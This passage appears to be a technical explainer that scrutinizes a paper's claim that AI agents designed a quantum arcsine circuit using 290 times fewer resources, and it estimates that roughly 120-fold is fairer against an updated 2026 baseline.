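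Trying every combination of y and b would take the same core about 12 years. But the circuit only has to add z(y) to whatever b contains, so random values of b should reveal most mistakes. A proof rules out the rare mistakes that random values could miss.

Kickmix tests don't work for the three simulations because their circuits imitate or measure the behaviour of interacting particles, which involves large superpositions. Even the enzyme circuit is far too large to simulate in full.

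The parallel search problem is to find marked items in an unsorted list in as few rounds of queries as possible, where each round can include several queries. The specification concerns lists that grow without limit, but a test can check only particular lengths. The measure of efficiency here is the expected number of rounds, not the number of T gates.

A proof can even cover a circuit that nobody has written out in full. The simulation of the light-sensitive molecule uses 3,326,848 rotations. The agents proved that suitable rotations exist and how many T gates they would take, without calculating their angles. An ordinary computer could find the angles with a known method, but no one has yet done so for a circuit this size. The baseline's angles haven't been calculated either, so neither circuit has a complete list of gates to test.

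### Three steps to 369,800

AI agents had already used kickmix tests to design a circuit for arcsin(C/x), the form used in the linear-equations algorithm, but the circuit worked only on a limited range of inputs. Shirobokov and colleagues also began with kickmix tests, this time for the full range from −1 to 1. These tests let the agents try a design without first writing a proof for it.

| Stage | Qubits | T gates | Cost | Baseline cost divided by this |
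| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kickmix search | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217 |
| Lean, with gates that kickmix allows | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260 |
| Lean, with other gates as well | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292 |

The first search produced most of the improvement. Its circuit's cost was 1/217 of the baseline's, and the two later stages together reduced that cost by another 26%.

Shirobokov and colleagues then told the agents to start from this circuit and continue in Lean. For a while, the agents used only gates that a kickmix simulator could still simulate. They removed 732 T gates, equivalent to 183 Toffolis, and two qubits, which lowered the cost by 17%. Removing the gates accounted for about nine tenths of that reduction.

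The main text of the paper credits the resulting circuit, with a cost of 415,200, to the kickmix stage. But according to the fuller account in the arcsine appendix, the agents found it while working in Lean. Kickmix tests could have checked this circuit too, so a longer search with them might have reached the same cost. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from Lean and how much from giving the agents more time.

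The last 11% did depend on going beyond kickmix. The agents' circuit uses a different polynomial for each interval of inputs, and a part called the coefficient lookup produces the coefficients for the interval that contains y. The agents removed another 454 T gates by redesigning this lookup with gates that briefly put a coefficient qubit into a superposition. The kickmix simulator can't represent this step because it keeps only one bit pattern for each input.

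A more flexible simulator could in principle also test this circuit. Each superposition starts with one qubit and ends when that qubit holds its coefficient bit, so the simulator would only need to follow two patterns at a time. But someone would have had to anticipate the trick and extend the simulator first. The Lean library already covered all Clifford and T gates, so the agents could try the idea and prove that it worked without waiting for a new simulator.

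## What the 290-fold figure measures

The figure compares two estimated costs, each a number of T gates multiplied by a number of qubits. It is therefore the product of two separate ratios:

| | Baseline | Agents' circuit | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T gates | 440,576 | 3,698 | 119 |
| Qubits | 245 | 100 | 2.45 |
| Product | 107,941,120 | 369,800 | 292 |

Shirobokov and colleagues round 292 to 290.

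On a logarithmic scale, T gates account for 84% of the reduction and qubits for 16%. The largest saving came from dropping the square root. The baseline's square root uses 32 multiplications of 35-bit numbers: five in each of three Newton iterations, one to turn 1/√z into √z, and the same 16 again to erase everything. Each multiplication takes 8,376 T gates, more than twice as many as the agents' entire circuit. The agents' circuit needs no square root because it splits the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals, which get narrower towards 1, and uses a separate quadratic polynomial in each.

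The first kickmix search reached a ratio of 217, which accounts for 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The two later stages in Lean contributed 3% and 2%.

Google's announcement, which らぼまる quotes, calls the result "a 290x speedup for arcsin". "Speedup" is the wrong word for a reduction in the product of gates and qubits, and nobody has timed either circuit because no existing machine can run them. If a future machine used magic states one at a time at a steady rate, the new circuit would finish about 119 times faster. The remaining factor of 2.45 is a saving in memory, which would increase speed only if the algorithm could use the freed qubits to compute other arcsines. Even then, only two whole copies of the new circuit would fit into 245 qubits.

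### Reasons the ratio could be higher

The baseline's 245 qubits are all workspace, while the agents' 100 include the 50 that hold the input and output. Adding the three registers that the baseline leaves out would bring its count to 350 qubits and raise the ratio to 417.

The baseline is also less accurate than the specification requires, and the effect of this on the comparison is hard to quantify. The next larger arcsine that Häner and colleagues tested uses 50-bit numbers and four Newton iterations. By their formula, it takes 220,411 Toffolis with a cubic polynomial, and its square root needs 400 qubits. It would use about 950 times the resources of the agents' circuit. But 50 bits are more than this task needs, so a designer using the 2018 method to meet the specification would probably choose a size between the two.

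### Reasons it could be lower

The polynomial's Toffoli count seems to come from the wrong table row in the 2018 paper. Using the count from the paper's formula instead lowers the ratio from 292 to 235.

The extra bits also require substantial resources. According to the 2018 formula for the whole arcsine, a 35-bit version needs 242 times the resources of the agents' circuit, and a 25-bit version needs 93 times as much. The 25-bit version would be far too inaccurate, but using the extra bits only where they matter would save some of the difference.

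The ratio also depends on the choice of adder. Häner and colleagues count 2n − 1 Toffolis for adding two n-bit numbers, because their adder computes the carries and then uses more Toffolis to erase them. Erasing the carries by measurement needs no T gates, which roughly halves the number of T gates in an addition and cuts the number in a controlled addition by about a third. Craig Gidney described this in *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (2018), one of the papers that Shirobokov and colleagues cite for counting four T gates per Toffoli. They use the newer count but keep the older adders. Since the baseline consists mostly of controlled additions, replacing the adders would lower the ratio to around 200, depending on how many extra qubits the carries need.

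### The baseline with a 2026 square root

The biggest problem with the 290-fold figure is that the baseline uses an old square-root circuit. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues estimate that the inverse-square-root circuit Khattar and colleagues published for their contest in October 2026 could cut the square root's gates by a factor of up to 10 and the baseline's total resource use by a factor of up to 3. A threefold cut to the baseline would lower the ratio to roughly 100.

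The gate counts give a slightly smaller reduction. The newer circuit's 7,735 Toffolis already include erasing the intermediate results, so they replace the whole 75,536 that the baseline spends on its square root. With the polynomial's 34,608, the total is 42,343 Toffolis, or 169,372 T gates. Multiplying by the circuit's 260 qubits gives about 44 million, which is 2.45 times below the published baseline and 119 times above the agents' circuit. (Both numbers match the ratios in the first table only by coincidence.)

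This calculation assumes that the new circuit can replace the old one directly, that a Toffoli still takes four T gates, and that the square root still sets the peak number of qubits. It also leaves out the multiplication that turns 1/√z into √z, which has to run forwards and backwards. The table adds that step, then further corrections one at a time.

| Version of the baseline | Toffolis | Qubits | Ratio |
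| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 110,144 | 245 | 292 |
| With the 2026 inverse square root | 42,343 | 260 | 119 |
| And multiplying by z | 46,531 | 260 | 131 |
| And the 2018 paper's own count for an arcsine polynomial | 27,491 | 260 | 77 |
| And the steps that choose and combine the two ranges | 34,474 | 260 | 97 |
| And registers for y and the polynomial's result | 34,474 | 330 | 123 |

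The corrections partly cancel, so the ratio stays close to its value after the first substitution. A factor of about 120 seems a better estimate than 290 of the improvement over what was available in October 2026, though it could easily be off by tens in either direction.

The newer circuit suits the task well. For inputs between 0.5 and 1, z is a whole-number multiple of 2⁻²⁴, with the multiplier ranging from 0 to about 4.2 million. The contest circuit takes 22-bit whole numbers, and its tests cover every value from 1 to 3,133,452. Larger values would need testing, and y = 1, where z is 0, would need separate treatment. The circuit's largest relative error is 2.84 × 10⁻⁸, which would add at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ to the arcsine's error, about a quarter of what the specification allows. A baseline with this square root would therefore also lose much of its accuracy disadvantage, although the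 polynomial would still need improving.

A more efficient square root can close only part of the 290-fold gap. In the 2018 paper, the arcsine polynomial for inputs up to 0.5 takes 7,784 Toffolis and 134 qubits. Running it forwards and backwards takes about 23 times the resources of the agents' circuit, which covers the full range. Even if the square root took no resources, a design based on the 2018 method would need a much more efficient polynomial to match the agents' circuit.

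Shirobokov and colleagues were stricter with two of their chemistry baselines, explaining that they wanted to compare their circuits with the strongest baseline available. For the light-sensitive molecule, they applied a tighter limit, published in 2026, on the number of simulation steps, which lowered the baseline from 6.77 × 10¹⁵ to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. For the enzyme, they added several recent improvements to the baseline, which lowered it from 2.26 × 10¹² to 1.09 × 10¹². Without these changes, their circuits' gains over the baselines would have been about 11-fold and 5-fold instead of 8.2-fold and 2.5-fold.

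The paper uses the 2018 arcsine circuit as its baseline and puts the newer circuit in a footnote. Its team almost certainly knew about the newer circuit, since five of the six people who wrote the October paper also worked on this one. The footnote discloses the problem, but the abstract lists the 290-fold figure beside the chemistry results as if all the baselines were equally up to date.

### What a whole algorithm gains

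An algorithm does other things besides computing arcsines, and those still take as many T gates as before. If the arcsine accounts for a share f of the T gates, replacing the 2018 circuit divides the algorithm's total by

1 / (1 − f + f/119).

The first column of the table below gives the arcsine's share in an algorithm that uses the 2018 circuit. The last column compares the new circuit with a version of that algorithm that already uses the 2026 square root, including the multiplication by z.

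| Arcsine's share of T gates | Reduction from the 2018 circuit | Reduction from the updated baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 1.09-fold | 1.04-fold |
| 37% | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 90% | 9.3-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 99% | 55-fold | 23-fold |

The 37% row matches the earlier example of loading tanh(x) with the full-range arcsine. The eight runs of the tanh circuit still take 184,760 Toffolis, so eliminating nearly all of the arcsine's gates reduces the total by only a little over a third. Further savings would have to come mainly from the tanh circuit. Even if the arcsine accounted for 90% of the gates, removing it entirely would reduce the total only 10-fold.

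The gain also shrinks when an algorithm uses the routine, because each conversion has to compute the angle and then erase it. The baseline's 440,576 T gates cover both steps if the intermediate results are kept during the rotation, which takes extra qubits. The agents' circuit clears its scratch qubits in one run but doesn't erase the angle, so it has to run a second time, for a total of 7,396 T gates. The controlled rotations add about 1,500 T gates to each version, so the whole conversion needs about 50 times fewer T gates, not 119. Algorithms that can use the comparison method don't benefit because they don't need to compute an arcsine.

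The saving in qubits shrinks even faster, because the part of an algorithm that needs the most qubits sets its peak. The 2018 tanh circuit uses 205 qubits. An algorithm that used both it and the old arcsine would need at least 245, and replacing the arcsine couldn't bring that below 205. Qubits that store other data during the arcsine also count toward the total. If there were 1,000 of them, the total would fall from 1,245 to 1,100, a factor of 1.13 instead of 2.45, and the reduction in qubits times T gates for the arcsine step would be about 135-fold.

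The new circuit could still matter a great deal in absolute terms. Shirobokov and colleagues describe a medium-term machine with about 1,000 logical qubits that can apply about a billion T gates. A linear-equations problem with a condition number of 1,000 might need roughly a thousand conversions. These would take about 442 million T gates with the baseline, or 44% of that machine's limit, and about 9 million with the agents' circuit, or less than 1%. That would leave almost all of the machine's T gates for the rest of the algorithm. Most of this benefit would remain under a fairer baseline, because even the updated one would use nearly a fifth of the limit.

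As Shirobokov and colleagues describe them, none of the paper's three simulations computes an arcsine. The simulations improved 11.8-fold for the fusion fuel, 8.2-fold for the light-sensitive molecule and 2.5-fold for the enzyme because of other changes. These figures are much smaller than 290 because they cover whole simulations rather than one subroutine.

The molecule simulation avoids this kind of arithmetic even where a designer might have expected it, in producing weights proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles. The circuit compares r² with registers in equal superposition and looks up a coefficient according to how many of them hold smaller values. Averaged over the superposition, this gives a polynomial close to 1/r, with no square root or angle to compute. It uses 3,060 T gates per step, fewer than one run of the new arcsine, while the method it replaced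 used about 19,800. The enzyme simulation uses many rotations, but an ordinary computer calculates their angles in advance.

### Where qubits times T gates misjudges a machine

The agents' circuit uses fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the baseline, so it is more efficient no matter how a machine's builders weigh the two, though the size of the improvement depends on the machine.

Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines. If the number of qubits alone determined whether an algorithm could run, the improvement would be 2.45-fold. With a score that squares the number of qubits, as in Khattar and colleagues' decoding benchmark, it would be 715-fold.

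The product also excludes the space needed to make magic states, which could be a large part of the machine for a small circuit. If the equipment took up as much room as 100 logical qubits, the totals would be 345 and 200, and the ratio would fall from 292 to about 206.

A machine with more of this equipment could apply many T gates at once. Its running time would depend on the T depth, which is the number of layers of T gates when those that can run at the same time are grouped into one layer. A long addition has a high T depth because each carry depends on the one before, while separate entries in a table can often be computed at the same time. Shirobokov and colleagues suggest that qubits times T depth may be the better measure for such machines. Their comparison of the arcsine circuits lists gate and qubit counts but not T depths, so the improvement on this measure is unknown.

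Some designs store idle qubits more compactly than active ones. During the baseline's last Newton iteration, 70 of its 245 qubits only hold earlier estimates until the circuit erases them. Storing those 70 compactly would reduce the space the baseline needs, and so reduce the benefit of eliminating them.

The ratio also depends on how heavily a Toffoli is weighted relative to a T gate, and this weighting determines which of the agents' last two circuits is better. The final circuit, with the redesigned coefficient lookup, has 776 ANDs and 594 separate T gates, while the previous version has 1,038 ANDs and no separate T gates.

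| T gates per Toffoli | Circuit before the new lookup | Final circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4,152 | 3,698 |
| 2 | 2,076 | 2,146 |

At four T gates per Toffoli, the new lookup reduces the T count by 11%. At two, the rate that McArdle and colleagues used for their tanh estimates, it increases the count by 3%. The counts are equal at about 2.3. The lower rate is plausible because one of the designs that Shirobokov and colleagues cite turns a magic state for one Toffoli into two T states. On a machine built that way, the new lookup, which depended on Lean's wider choice of gates, would make the circuit slightly worse, lowering the ratio from 260 for the kickmix-compatible circuit to 251 for the final one.

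### Reception and later circuits

Early news coverage mostly repeated the announcement. 凤凰网 reported a 290-fold acceleration, and its headline claimed a 290-fold gain in computing efficiency, though its summary added that the results show only a reduction in the resources the algorithms need. It seems that by early December 2026 no independent specialist had published an assessment of the arcsine circuit, and no circuit that does the same task with fewer resources had appeared.

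The closest alternative may be the earlier AI-designed circuit for arcsin(C/x), but its restricted range makes their resource requirements hard to compare. The inverse square root routine will probably improve sooner. When the contest ends and Khattar and colleagues release their own improved circuit, the updated baseline will fall again.
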